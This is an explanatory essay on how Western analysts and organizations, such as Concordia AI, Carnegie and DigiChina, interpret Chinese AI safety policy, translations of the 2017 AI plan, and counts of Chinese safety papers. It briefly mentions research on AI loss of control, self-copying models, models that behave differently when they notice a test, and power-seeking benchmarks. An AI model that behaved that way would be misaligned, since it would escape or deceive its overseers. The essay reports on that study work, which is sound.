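# How Western readers learn about Chinese AI safety: the organizations, reports and dialogues that carry Chinese views abroad

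## The organizations that report on Chinese AI safety, and why their accounts are disputed

Most Western officials, AI researchers and company staff learn about Chinese policy on AI risk secondhand, because few of them read Chinese and most of the evidence is in Chinese: Party resolutions, regulations, technical standards, speeches, company pledges and research papers. A few organizations find these texts, translate or summarize them, and interpret them in English. Several also arrange meetings between Chinese and foreign experts.

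Their work matters because much of the Western argument over AI policy relies on a claim about China. As Thompson (2026) lays out the argument in *How China Thinks About AI*, America must slow AI development before a machine escapes human control, but it cannot slow down unless China does, and China will not, so America cannot either. Yet Thompson, an American journalist, kept meeting people in the AI industry who told him they were not experts on China and then defended a strategy that depends on knowing what China will do.

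He dealt with the problem by calling and emailing a dozen specialists, including Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and Jordan Schneider, who edits the newsletter ChinaTalk. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about how AI treaties might fail, also credits Sheehan and the writers around ChinaTalk with the serious work on China's domestic AI governance, along with the translator Jeff Ding and the Beijing organization Concordia AI. Researchers in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *China AI Governance* group say research in this area is scarce. Because so few people write about it, one author's mistake or slant can reach many readers.

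### Who writes about Chinese AI safety

Concordia AI is the main bridging organization. Such organizations explain Chinese AI safety work to foreigners and foreign work to Chinese readers, and often convene meetings between the two groups. Brian Tse founded and runs Concordia AI, which describes itself as a social enterprise and has offices in Beijing and Singapore. It publishes an annual report, *State of AI Safety in China*, and a newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. It also runs a platform that evaluates the risks of leading models and hosts a forum at the World AI Conference (WAIC), China's largest annual AI gathering.

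Concordia's staff hold positions in both Chinese and foreign organizations. *Brian Tse*, a profile page at the Western research institute GovAI, lists Tse as an adviser to WAIC, a member of the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance and a GovAI affiliate. His colleague Kwan Yee Ng is in the writing group of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio (2026). Concordia also produces some of the Chinese safety work that foreigners read about. The publications listed on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast page *Chinese AI* include a risk management framework that Concordia wrote with Shanghai AI Lab, a leading research laboratory. Concordia therefore has inside knowledge of the field, but also a stake in how the field is seen.

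Sheehan and Scott Singer co-direct the Carnegie Endowment's China AI Initiative in Washington. Its researchers use Chinese-language sources and fieldwork to write papers on Chinese AI regulation, industry and safety policy. Singer also convenes unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts.

Oxford has two groups that work on China. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's China group aims to explain China's AI industry and governance, and supports decision-makers and dialogues. The Oxford China Policy Lab aims to reduce the global risks of competition between the United States and China. Its director is a former American diplomat in China, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Kayla Blomquist*. Hogg reports in *How the UK can compete in AI, changing seasons & more* that the Lab's staff briefed dozens of diplomats, officials and leaders within a year and submitted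 evidence to a committee of the British Parliament.

Some people belong to more than one of these groups. According to his Just Security author page, Scott Singer co-founded the Oxford China Policy Lab and is an affiliate of the Oxford Martin initiative. Thompson quotes a ChinaTalk essay by Zilan Qian, whom he identifies as an Oxford China Policy Lab associate. Qian also holds posts at Carnegie and GovAI. When Carnegie and Oxford agree about China, their opinions are therefore not always independent.

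The Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing run a dialogue in which American and Chinese experts and former officials meet to discuss AI and national security. Participants publish some of the results. Diplomats call unofficial talks like these Track II and official talks between governments Track I. Track I talks on this subject have been rare. American and Chinese officials met about AI risk in May 2024 but held no second meeting under the Biden administration. In September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular government dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for communicating about incidents.

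Translation projects leave more of the interpretation to the reader. DigiChina, at Stanford University, publishes English versions of Chinese technology laws and policy documents. Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI. *ChinAI #343* presents a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank that tests AI models. *ChinAI #351* covers the safety evaluations that CAICT invited companies to register for in 2026.

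The engagement-oriented reports come from people who favour dialogue with China about AI risk or work on it, and most of the reports' critics work at other institutions. The China Media Project studies Chinese media and the Party's political language, and its researcher Alex Colville has criticized Sheehan and Singer by name. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is an American organization concerned with technological competition. Its director for global partnerships, Channing Lee, made the sceptical case in September 2026. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank, also treats Chinese AI largely as a national security question.

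### Safety, security and control

In English, AI safety usually means preventing harm from a system's own errors or unintended behaviour, and security means protection against people who intend harm. Governments also use "security" for the protection of the state, and sometimes of the people who run it. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers all these meanings, so a translator has to choose one English word or, as Ding does, print both with a slash between them.

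Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass-casualty misuse of AI. It includes loss of control (失控), when humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Both terms come up mainly in discussion of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The word "control" is ambiguous. During his Washington visit, Xi said that AI must stay under human control. An AI researcher will take this as a remark about loss of control, but Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, asks whose control he meant.

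### Chinese institutions and the force of their documents

The Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs (together, the party-state) speak about AI through many bodies, six of which appear very often in the English-language reports.

| Body | What it is | What it produces on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Party centre | Xi Jinping and the top leadership bodies | Resolutions, speeches and study sessions that set direction |
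| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Main regulator of online content and generative AI; also a Party organ | Binding rules; registration of models and algorithms |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | The science ministry | Trial rules on ethics review of research, issued jointly with other bodies |
| TC260 | Standards committee for cybersecurity, under CAC supervision | Technical standards; the AI Safety Governance Framework |
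| CAICT | State-affiliated think tank | Research reports and model tests |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Research laboratory | Papers; a frontier risk framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines" |

The bodies overlap in their leadership. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the director of Shanghai AI Lab chairs TC260's new working group on AI safety, and CAICT is among the vice-chairs. But Lee judges that the people who work on frontier risk have far less authority than the security apparatus and the industrial ministries, whose job is to spread AI through the economy quickly.

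China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries set up is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted how little public reporting there was on it.

Only some of this output is legally binding. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk, Ng separates hard measures from soft ones. The hard measures are the regulations on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, most of them led by the CAC. They require developers to register their models and submit a safety self-assessment. A resolution from the Third Plenum, a major Party meeting in July 2024, called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. It is an authoritative signal to officials, who must turn it into rules before companies can comply with it. Voluntary standards, governance frameworks, think-tank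 reports, company pledges and diplomatic statements impose no legal duty by themselves.

A single issue of Concordia AI's newsletter may cover both finalized rules and proposals. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers a finalized regulation and a standards body's report proposing eight new standards for AI agents. Even a provision in a law may not create new obligations. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the AI clause in China's revised Cybersecurity Law adds no new legal requirements.

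A voluntary standard can gain force through a binding rule, and one such case is important to the dispute. Ng explained that developers' compulsory self-assessments largely followed a TC260 technical document of February 2024. The document advised companies to watch for long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but required no concrete tests for them. TC260 then began to turn it into a national standard, and the first draft, in May 2024, left out the long-term risks. Under the standards that followed in 2025, according to Colville, companies must keep at least 2,000 test questions, update them at least monthly, and guard against 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top of the list. A model has to pass before it can launch legally in China. The binding requirements therefore deal heavily with political content,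 while loss of control appears mostly in voluntary documents.

### What the two sides disagree about

In mid-September 2026, a reader of English-language news could find either view of China within a day or so. The Straits Times opened *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) by reporting that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worried researchers at the American AI company Anthropic. CNA (2026) used the same headline, with a summary saying that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, led with an essay by the minister of state security, who listed a threat to the political regime among AI's six main risks.

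Authors who favor engagement with China see themselves as correcting a false belief. In the Carnegie Council podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Ng recalled that after ChatGPT launched, influential people argued that China did not care about AI risk and was unlikely to act on it. (The Carnegie Council is separate from the Carnegie Endowment.) In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Tse calls that belief wrong, and dangerous because it gives Americans an excuse to race. He points out that Xi chaired a Politburo study session in April 2025 and warned of "unprecedented" risks. The national emergency plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics. Regulators require safety assessments before a generative AI service launches and have removed more than 3,500 non-compliant products from the market.

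This is enough to refute the claim that China ignores AI risk, but it is weaker evidence that China worries about catastrophe. Ng acknowledges that the binding regulations had concentrated on social stability and data security, so assessments and removals under them may have had nothing to do with loss of control. Ng's argument is more careful than Tse's list, but it is about what regulators could do later. Ng plausibly argues that they could use the registry and the self-assessments to address frontier risks, for example by asking developers to test whether a model helps people build biological weapons.

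Sceptics reply that engagement-oriented authors select and translate the evidence so that China looks more like-minded than it is. Their reading is hawkish in that it explains Chinese statements on AI risk mainly by strategic competition or regime security. Lee argues that the American debate is about safety versus speed, while the Chinese debate is about the Party's control over information and social order versus speed. Lee's best evidence is the minister's essay, which begins with hostile forces using synthetic media to stir up division and prescribes stronger Party leadership, but doesn't call for slower development. But the minister runs an intelligence service whose duties include political security, so one would expect him to start there, and his essay is a poor guide to views at the science ministry or the standards committee.

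Colville also tested Chinese chatbots by asking them to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek returned official-sounding statements but no programmes, while Alibaba's model named some and praised government work in the region. The test shows that approved models censor, which engagement-oriented authors do not deny, but it cannot show whether the same companies check their models for dangerous capabilities. No one has much evidence on that question. Lee cites a report that DeepSeek runs such evaluations internally and does not publish the results.

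The two sides disagree less about the facts than their headlines suggest. Lee grants that loss of control has a place in Chinese policy and that the latest governance framework recognizes it. Colville thinks scientists are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks. On the other side, Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, presents Beijing's safety concerns as rising but still tied to geopolitical competition. Singer and two co-authors ask in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* whether CnAISDA might be mostly talk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* told foreign readers, among its key takeaways, that a major Chinese think tank ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, a finding that a propagandist would be unlikely to highlight. The two sides still disagree mainly about how much a non-binding framework or a scientist's warning reveals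 about what the party-state will do, when its enforceable rules mostly address other issues.

### From a Chinese text to a Western decision

The dispute over an AI safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 shows where an account can be skewed before it reaches Western readers. Choosing to write about the pledge instead of the content standards then in preparation is already a judgement. Translation can also affect the account. The pledge appeared in Chinese and English, so it addressed readers both in China and abroad, and the English version translated *anquan* as "safety and security".

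Singer thought the pledge showed a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks. But Colville read it alongside the 2025 standards, which ten of the pledge's 17 signatories had contributed to, and concluded that the companies had in mind a Party-led programme that puts political security first.

Authors also work under pressures that could bias their accounts. Singer organizes dialogues that need Chinese participants, and he and Sheehan have written a paper with two scientists who contributed to those standards. Concordia works under Chinese law. SCSP exists to strengthen America's competitive position, so its staff have reasons to judge China less favorably. These pressures don't prove anyone wrong, but they give readers reason to check the documents.

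Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Colville quotes this as a sign of how far the belief in convergence had spread among Western developers, though he does not trace where Clark got that view.

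## How Western analysts read China's AI plans from 2017 to 2019

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina recalled in *AI Policy and China* that governments and markets around the world took notice. They mainly noticed the goal for 2030, which English readers understood as a promise to lead the world. These years did much to create the picture of China racing for AI supremacy with little thought for safety, and much of the later writing that favors engagement responds to that picture.

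### What was in the plan

Under the plan, China would match the most advanced countries in AI by 2020 and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025 it would lead the world in some AI technologies. By 2030 it would lead in the whole field, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion. The State Council admitted that China was well behind in basic theory, algorithms, high-end chips and top talent. It also said AI had an "irreplaceable" role in maintaining social stability, and it devoted a section to military-civil fusion, the sharing of technology between civilian organizations and the armed forces.

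Each step also has a target for rules: ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, initial laws and a capacity to assess and control AI's *anquan* by 2025, and a fuller system by 2030. In a chapter on safeguards, the drafters asked for traceability and accountability, a code of conduct for people who design AI products, and supervision of how algorithms are designed and used. They wanted officials to concentrate on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. They also proposed international research on 机器人异化, literally "robot alienation". 异化 is the Marxist term for alienation, and here it probably means machines turning against their makers' purposes. This proposal, which takes up part of one sentence, is the closest the plan comes to discussing loss of control.

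The first news reports led with industry. AP's *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030* described growing investment in self-driving cars and other advances. *Plan to put China in AI industry vanguard* (Ma, 2017), in the state-run China Daily, opened with the trillion-yuan target. The emphasis was fair, since most of the plan is about research and industry, but people who read only these reports would not have learned that the plan had a regulatory timetable.

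Within two weeks, on 1 August, four analysts provided a fuller account by publishing DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) with their own commentary, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017). They disagreed on some points. Rogier Creemers of Leiden thought the plan was more a wish list than a moonshot because it had no single clear objective. He also thought it wrong to see the plan merely as a ploy for world domination. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw it as a declining science ministry's attempt to stay relevant. They called its attention to regulation and ethics "uncommonly foresighted", so the translators pointed out the safety passages as soon as they published them.

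### "The primary center" or "a major center"

The State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) includes the words 成为世界主要人工智能创新中心 in its goal for 2030. Word for word, that is "become world 主要 AI innovation centre". 主要 can mean "main", "primary" or "major". Chinese has no articles and usually does not mark plurals, so the original leaves open whether China aims to be *the* centre or *a* centre, and a translator has to choose.

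The English versions differ, and Chinese outlets disagreed as much as foreign ones did. Wang (2017) wrote *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030* for the state broadcaster CGTN. Yicai Global, a Chinese business news service, published *China issues guidelines on developing AI*. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs made its own full translation of the State Council's plan, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017).

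| Version | English wording | What a reader would infer |
|---|---|---|
| DigiChina | "the world's primary AI innovation center" | China ranks first |
| Wang, for CGTN | "the world's premier" centre | China ranks first |
| State Council, in the Foundation's translation | "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world" | There is one such centre, though "major" is weaker than "primary" |
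| AP | a "leading world center" | China is among the leaders |
| Yicai Global | "a global innovation center" | China is one of several, with no claim about rank |

The plan contains evidence for both readings. Its opening pages use the same construction in 世界主要发达国家, "the world's major developed countries", which is plainly plural, and the stated hope of joining the front ranks of innovative countries also suits "a major centre". But the 2025 goal makes AI the 主要 driving force of industrial upgrading, where 主要 means "main", and the ambition to occupy the "commanding heights" of AI fits "the primary centre". Wang Zhigang, a senior science ministry official, explained the goals in an interview with the state news agency Xinhua, but its editors used the same ambiguous phrase in a heading.

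DigiChina's wording is a legitimate translation, but it implies a single leading centre, which the State Council's text does not specify. "One of the world's major AI innovation centres" is at least as good. Both full translations also omit the word 总体 ("overall") from the same sentence. With that word included, the goals rise from some technologies being world-leading in 2025 to the field as a whole being world-leading in 2030. That is very ambitious, but more than one country can be at a world-leading level.

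The stronger translation of 主要, "primary" rather than "major", spread among Western analysts. The entry in the OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan* uses "primary". Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, quoted the same word and called the goal "attention-grabbing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is China Taking the Lead in AI?* later described the plan as an intention to "lead the world" and a cause of considerable unease in the United States. Ding (2018), though sceptical of the race story, also chose "primary" in his own translation for *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, and described the plan's last step as "achieving primacy in AI innovation". If 主要 means only "major", primacy is Ding's inference and not the State Council's goal.

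### Four analysts and their evidence

Elsa Kania, one of the four DigiChina translators, wrote the most influential analysis of China's plans for military AI. Her report for CNAS, *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017), uses "premier" where the joint translation has "primary". She drew on openly available official plans, articles by Chinese officers and scholars, technical papers and press reports, and on conversations with academics from the People's Liberation Army (PLA). She found that PLA thinkers expected a shift to "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI would be as basic as information technology is now. Some foresaw a "singularity" on the battlefield, when combat would move too fast for human thought to keep up. Kania expected the PLA to worry about keeping such systems controllable, but thought it might be more willing than the American military to take humans out of the loop.

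She hedged these claims. The PLA seemed to have no formal AI strategy, its officers probably disagreed, and some of their enthusiasm was perhaps irrational. The press was less careful. The Next Web's *China inches toward AI supremacy as US continues to ignore science* (2017) said that the American lead would last five more years and then vanish. Exactly five years after that article appeared on 30 November 2017, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Chinese companies had to catch up. The military writing Kania collected can show what soldiers want from AI, but not how much influence soldiers have on Chinese AI policy.

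Ding, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to dispel four "myths": that the 2017 plan was the start of Chinese AI planning, that Chinese policy was top-down and monolithic, that China was winning an AI arms race, and that hardly anyone in China discussed AI safety. He worked from translated texts, statistics and conversations with people who had advised Chinese companies and institutions. He compared the plan with earlier Chinese technology programmes, such as the one for biotechnology, and found many similarities, including disputes between ministries over who would be in charge.

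To test the arms-race claim, Ding divided AI development into four drivers: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial sector. He used proxy measures to estimate each country's share of the world total for each driver, then combined the results into an index from 0 to 100. China scored 17 and the United States 33. China was ahead only in data, and the two countries would have tied only if data counted more than four times as much as each of the other drivers. Ding called the index a first cut, and the exact scores are not very reliable. The index is more useful for showing how much the claim that China was winning depended on the weight given to data.

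Kai-Fu Lee, who had run Google's business in China and then founded a venture capital firm there, argued in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that the main discoveries in deep learning had already been made. He thought the task now was to apply them, and that data, tough entrepreneurs and a helpful government mattered more for this than elite researchers. His evidence was his own career and the start-ups he knew. He understood Chinese technology companies better than the other three analysts did, but he also invested in them. He treated job losses as the pressing danger and superintelligence as remote, much as the State Council had put employment first.

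Gregory Allen based *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, which CNAS published in February 2019, on documents and four trips to China in the second half of 2018, where he met diplomats, military researchers and company executives. He concluded that China's leaders saw AI as essential to future military and economic power, but he also found officials who feared an arms race. He described a speech by Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, who urged countries to cooperate against the threat from AI, and another by an executive of the arms maker Norinco, who predicted battlefields without human fighters. Both spoke at forums with foreign guests. These speeches and Allen's meetings show what Chinese officials and executives were willing to tell foreigners, which can differ from what they tell each other.

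These analysts formed a small circle. Kania and Allen both wrote for CNAS, and Ding thanked Kania, Goodrich and Brian Tse for their comments. Tse later founded Concordia AI.

### The Beijing AI Principles

When Ding wrote, he had only modest evidence that Chinese experts discussed AI safety. His best example was a book by the research institute of the technology company Tencent. The book discussed the Asilomar AI Principles, which mostly Western researchers had drawn up in 2017, and called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. Ding noted that other Chinese AI leaders dismissed such talk.

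In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a new government-backed research institute, published the Beijing AI Principles together with leading universities and companies. The text appeared in both Chinese and English. It went well beyond the 2017 plan on catastrophic risk, asking countries to avoid a "malicious AI race" and encouraging research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work) and superintelligence.

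Western reactions to the principles ranged from suspicion to acceptance. MIT Technology Review asked why Beijing suddenly cared about AI ethics, and pointed to the government's use of AI for surveillance. Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared the principles with similar documents from around the world, 36 in all, and found that the documents shared many themes. The suspicious reading did not distinguish the scientists who wrote the principles from the police who run the surveillance cameras. The Harvard comparison, however, covered only what the documents said, and the principles were not binding.

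Three weeks later a more official body, the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, published a similar set of governance principles (*新一代人工智能治理原则*), which is easy to confuse with the first document. It has eight headings, including "safe and controllable" (安全可控). The office in charge of carrying out the 2017 plan had set up the committee, so its text was closer to government policy. The text called for continuing research on the potential risks of more advanced AI, but did not use the word "superintelligence". Anyone who cites the Beijing principles as the Chinese government's view of superintelligence is therefore relying on the less authoritative document.

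### Which claims held up

Observers who saw little regulation in these years were right. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment history calls the period from 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era" and describes its regulation as "minimal". This soon changed. According to Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), China was the first country to adopt detailed, binding rules on some of the most common uses of AI. It did so in 2021 and 2022, well before the plan's 2025 deadline for initial laws. The plan's ethics passages would not have helped anyone predict what was in these rules, because they began with the Party's worries about online content. Officials, scholars, journalists and companies then shaped the rules, which supports Ding's view that Chinese policy was not monolithic.

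Ding was also right that a safety debate was emerging. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment judged that experts in the safety association CnAISDA "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophic risks. The debate has had much less effect on regulation. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that the authorities still focused mainly on information security and content, and judged that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to win support. The evidence from CAICT's work is mixed. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding noted that the think tank now lists "value alignment lapses" among unknown risks. But while its safety benchmark covered topics such as "appeal for power" in April 2024, the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

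Kai-Fu Lee was surest that the age of discovery in AI was over, and this was the worst part of his forecast. The large language models behind ChatGPT showed that it was not over, and training them took huge numbers of advanced chips, in which China was weak. The State Council had admitted that weakness in 2017, and it persists. In April 2026, Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called for "full-chain breakthroughs in core technologies" so that China could withstand containment, as Trivium China reported in *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026). Lee was more right about the importance of putting AI to use. The 2027 goals in the State Council's "AI+" policy of 2025, translated by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, include a penetration rate above 70% for AI agents and smart devices.

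ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* points out that that policy does not mention defence, whereas the 2017 plan had a whole section on it. This fits Ding's judgement that economic benefit was the main immediate motive. It is poor evidence against Kania's military reading, though, because the PLA would be unlikely to publish its intentions in a policy on economic and social adoption. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon, so she was right about the direction. Her suggestion that the PLA might take humans out of the loop is harder to check. In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement does not cover other weapons.

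Some analysts still read the 2017 plan as the start of a race. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research organization, traces a "clear throughline" from it to artificial general intelligence as an explicit policy goal. Later documents may support that reading, but the plan itself offers little support for it. Its Chinese text uses the term for general AI (通用人工智能) only once, in a box of research topics, although it also expresses hope for combined human and machine systems that approach or exceed human intelligence.

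## How Concordia AI compiles its State of AI Safety in China reports

In 2018, the best example Ding found of Chinese discussion of AI safety was a single book. By October 2023, Concordia AI had enough material for a report of about 160 pages, which Brian Tse shared with other guests at Britain's AI Safety Summit. Concordia has since published three more editions of *State of AI Safety in China*, in May 2024, 2025 and July 2026. After the first report, its staff briefed more than a dozen organizations, including Brookings and Google DeepMind, so its choices about what to count and whom to quote also affect people who never read the reports.

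### What goes into a report

Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Tse wrote the May 2024 edition, a set of 107 slides. It has six main parts, which Ng also listed in a talk presenting the report.

| Part | Main sources | What the sources leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic governance | Regulations, standards, legislative plans, ministers' essays, experts' drafts of an AI law | How officials apply the texts |
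| International governance | Declarations, UN resolutions, official summaries of meetings, a database of unofficial dialogues | Whether a signature changes anything in China |
| Technical research | A database of papers and preprints | Whether companies use the research |
| Expert views | Joint statements, articles, speeches | How common the views are |
| Company practice | Technical reports on models, company reports, executives' claims | What companies do but do not publish |
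| Public opinion | Polls, mostly by media outlets | What a representative sample would answer |

Most of this material is public, so a reader who knows Chinese can check it. The evidence is weakest on companies and public opinion. For instance, a senior vice president of the payments company Ant Group said that nearly 20% of the technical staff on its large models worked on ethics. Zhou, Ng and Tse warn that nobody can verify this, but say that Ant employees' work on an international testing standard partly supports it. That work shows that some Ant staff work on the subject, not that nearly 20% do. On public opinion, they found one new poll, in which 63% of respondents agreed that AI might get out of control. Over two-thirds of the respondents were under 35, and it wasn't clear what they took "loss of control" to mean.

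The State of AI Safety in China reports cover frontier AI and leave out autonomous weapons, data security and the protection of model weights (the files that make up a trained model). That scope is reasonable for a report on safety, but it excludes the evidence that hawkish analysts use most, such as the work of the military writers Kania studied. Readers who want to know how the party-state as a whole ranks the risks of AI also need to read those texts.

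Gabriel Wagner, Erik Lindblad, Ng and Tse wrote the 2026 edition, which covers July 2025 to June 2026. Concordia AI released it on 14 July, three days before WAIC opened, along with a website for exploring its database of papers and research groups. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) summarizes the main research findings. Concordia counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. It identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Lab co-wrote about one in ten papers.

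### How Concordia counts safety papers

The paper count is the most quotable number in the reports. To be counted in the 2024 edition, a paper had to concern safety, study a frontier model (mainly large models, or AI models for scientific research), and include a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. Preprints counted as well as published papers.

Concordia's staff built the dataset, with help from affiliates and collaborators, and outside reviewers suggested improvements to the method. They then sorted the papers into categories adapted from the American researcher Dan Hendrycks:

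- Alignment, which means controlling what AI systems tend to do and making their actions benefit society.
- Robustness, or resistance to attacks and other disturbances.
- Systemic safety, which covers wider risks such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes.
- Monitoring, which includes tests for dangerous abilities and attempts to explain a model's inner workings.

The full rules are in a guide attached to the database. The report itself has no figure for how often two people would sort the same paper the same way, although many papers must have been borderline.

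These categories are broad enough to include watermarking and deepfake detection as well as tests of whether a model seeks power. FLAMES, a Shanghai AI Lab benchmark and one of the notable papers, checks models against both general standards of harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony. Readers who take "frontier AI safety" to mean loss of control will therefore overestimate how many of the papers are about it.

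"Chinese" is also a loose label. One of the 11 key groups in 2024 was at Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company. Another was a team at the Chinese company ByteDance, whose safety researchers were based in the United States. Including these groups is reasonable because research crosses borders, but it makes the count a poor measure of national effort.

### What the growth figures mean

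Zhou, Ng and Tse reported an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the six months before their report, up from 6 a month over the previous seven months. Those averages imply a dataset of about 130 papers. The following series combines them with the later figures and dates each average to the middle of its period.

| Interval | Papers per month | Growth | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
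| Mid-2023 to early 2024 | 6 to 15 | 2.5 times | About 5 months |
| Early 2024 to June 2025 | 15 to 36 | 2.4 times | About 13 months |
| June 2025 to April 2026 | 36 to 57 | 1.6 times | About 15 months |

Output rose nearly tenfold in less than three years. It grew fastest in the year after ChatGPT's release and has since doubled roughly every 13 to 15 months.

The latest growth rate is the least certain. The first two figures are averages over about half a year, while the last two, from EconoTimes, are for single months. Monthly counts of this size vary considerably by chance, and AI researchers tend to post papers around conference deadlines. If the standard deviation is the square root of the count, as is usual for counts, a rise from 36 to 57 is compatible with true growth of anywhere between about 4% and 140%. The April count was probably not unusually high, though. The Cognitive Revolution's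 *Nathan Goes to China*, the notes to a podcast episode about the American host Nathan Labenz's two weeks in China in July 2026, puts the figure in Concordia's database at 50 to 60 a month by the middle of the year.

The same notes give the starting point as "a couple of papers a month in 2023", but Concordia's average for most of that year was six. Labenz may have been speaking loosely, or the database may have changed since 2024. Starting from two papers a month instead of six makes the growth multiple three times as large.

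Even an exact count of safety papers would not show that Chinese researchers give safety a higher priority than before, because it leaves out how many papers they write in total. Suppose, using invented totals, that Chinese authors posted 500 papers a month on large models in early 2024 and 2,000 a month in 2026. The share about safety would then have fallen from 3% to slightly less, even though the number of safety papers nearly quadrupled. A foreign comparison would help, but Labenz can only guess that researchers in the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred safety papers a month. China has caught up if the low figure is right, but is far behind if the true number is in the hundreds.

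The definition may also have changed. In 2024 Concordia treated GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as examples of frontier models, and both are now far below the frontier. If Concordia kept the same threshold, more and more ordinary research on language models has become eligible. If it raised the threshold, the early and late figures measure different things. Because small models are excluded, a group that spent years attacking small image classifiers enters the count when it tries the same attacks on a large model, even if it has become no more interested in safety. Zhou, Ng and Tse noticed that few papers on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, qualified, partly because much of the work used smaller models.

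A count also does not measure quality. The 2024 report used senior researchers' past honours as a proxy: prizes at nine leading conferences and a place on a Stanford list of highly cited scientists. Eight of the 11 key groups had at least one senior safety author with such an honour. The report rightly called these measures "incomplete and lagging", since a prize for earlier work on computer vision reveals little about a new paper on deception. The measures also describe people at one point in time, so they cannot show that the research was getting better. Yet the executive summary opens by saying that the "relevance and quality" of Chinese research had risen substantially, while the matching headline in the body of the report refers to "relevance and quantity". "Quality" may be a slip, but the data support only the version with "quantity".

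Reading the papers is a better test. Labenz picked eight and found that most had close counterparts in Western work, including studies of whether models can copy themselves and whether they behave differently when they notice a test. These papers are good evidence that some Chinese researchers work on the problems that worry Western ones. But eight selected papers can't show what a typical one is like, because Concordia's database must now hold several hundred.

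Funding would be a better measure of priority than the number of papers, and the 2024 report has a little information on it. China's national science foundation had issued its first call for projects on value alignment, worth 3 million yuan (about $400,000), with two of its six research directions on safety. A larger call, for 20 million yuan, had one direction out of 11 on safety. Those sums were small, and updating the list every year would be more informative than counting papers.

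Counts of what companies publish about their own models also give a different picture. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine had results at or before launch. The percentage is a harsh measure, because the count starts before ChatGPT and almost certainly includes many minor variants. Companies may also have run tests without publishing the results. The Cognitive Revolution reports that five out of ten companies publish safety evaluations. Both figures can be true, because the second counts a company as a publisher even if it reports on only one model in fifty. Either way, a boom in university papers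 has not led most developers to publish test results routinely.

### How Concordia chooses research groups and experts

To find the key research groups, Concordia looked at each paper's last two or three authors, who in this field are usually the senior people guiding the work. A group qualified if one of its researchers was among those last authors on at least three frontier safety papers. Anyone with the database can repeat this method, but it favours large laboratories, where a professor may put their name to many students' papers, and it ignores how much each paper matters.

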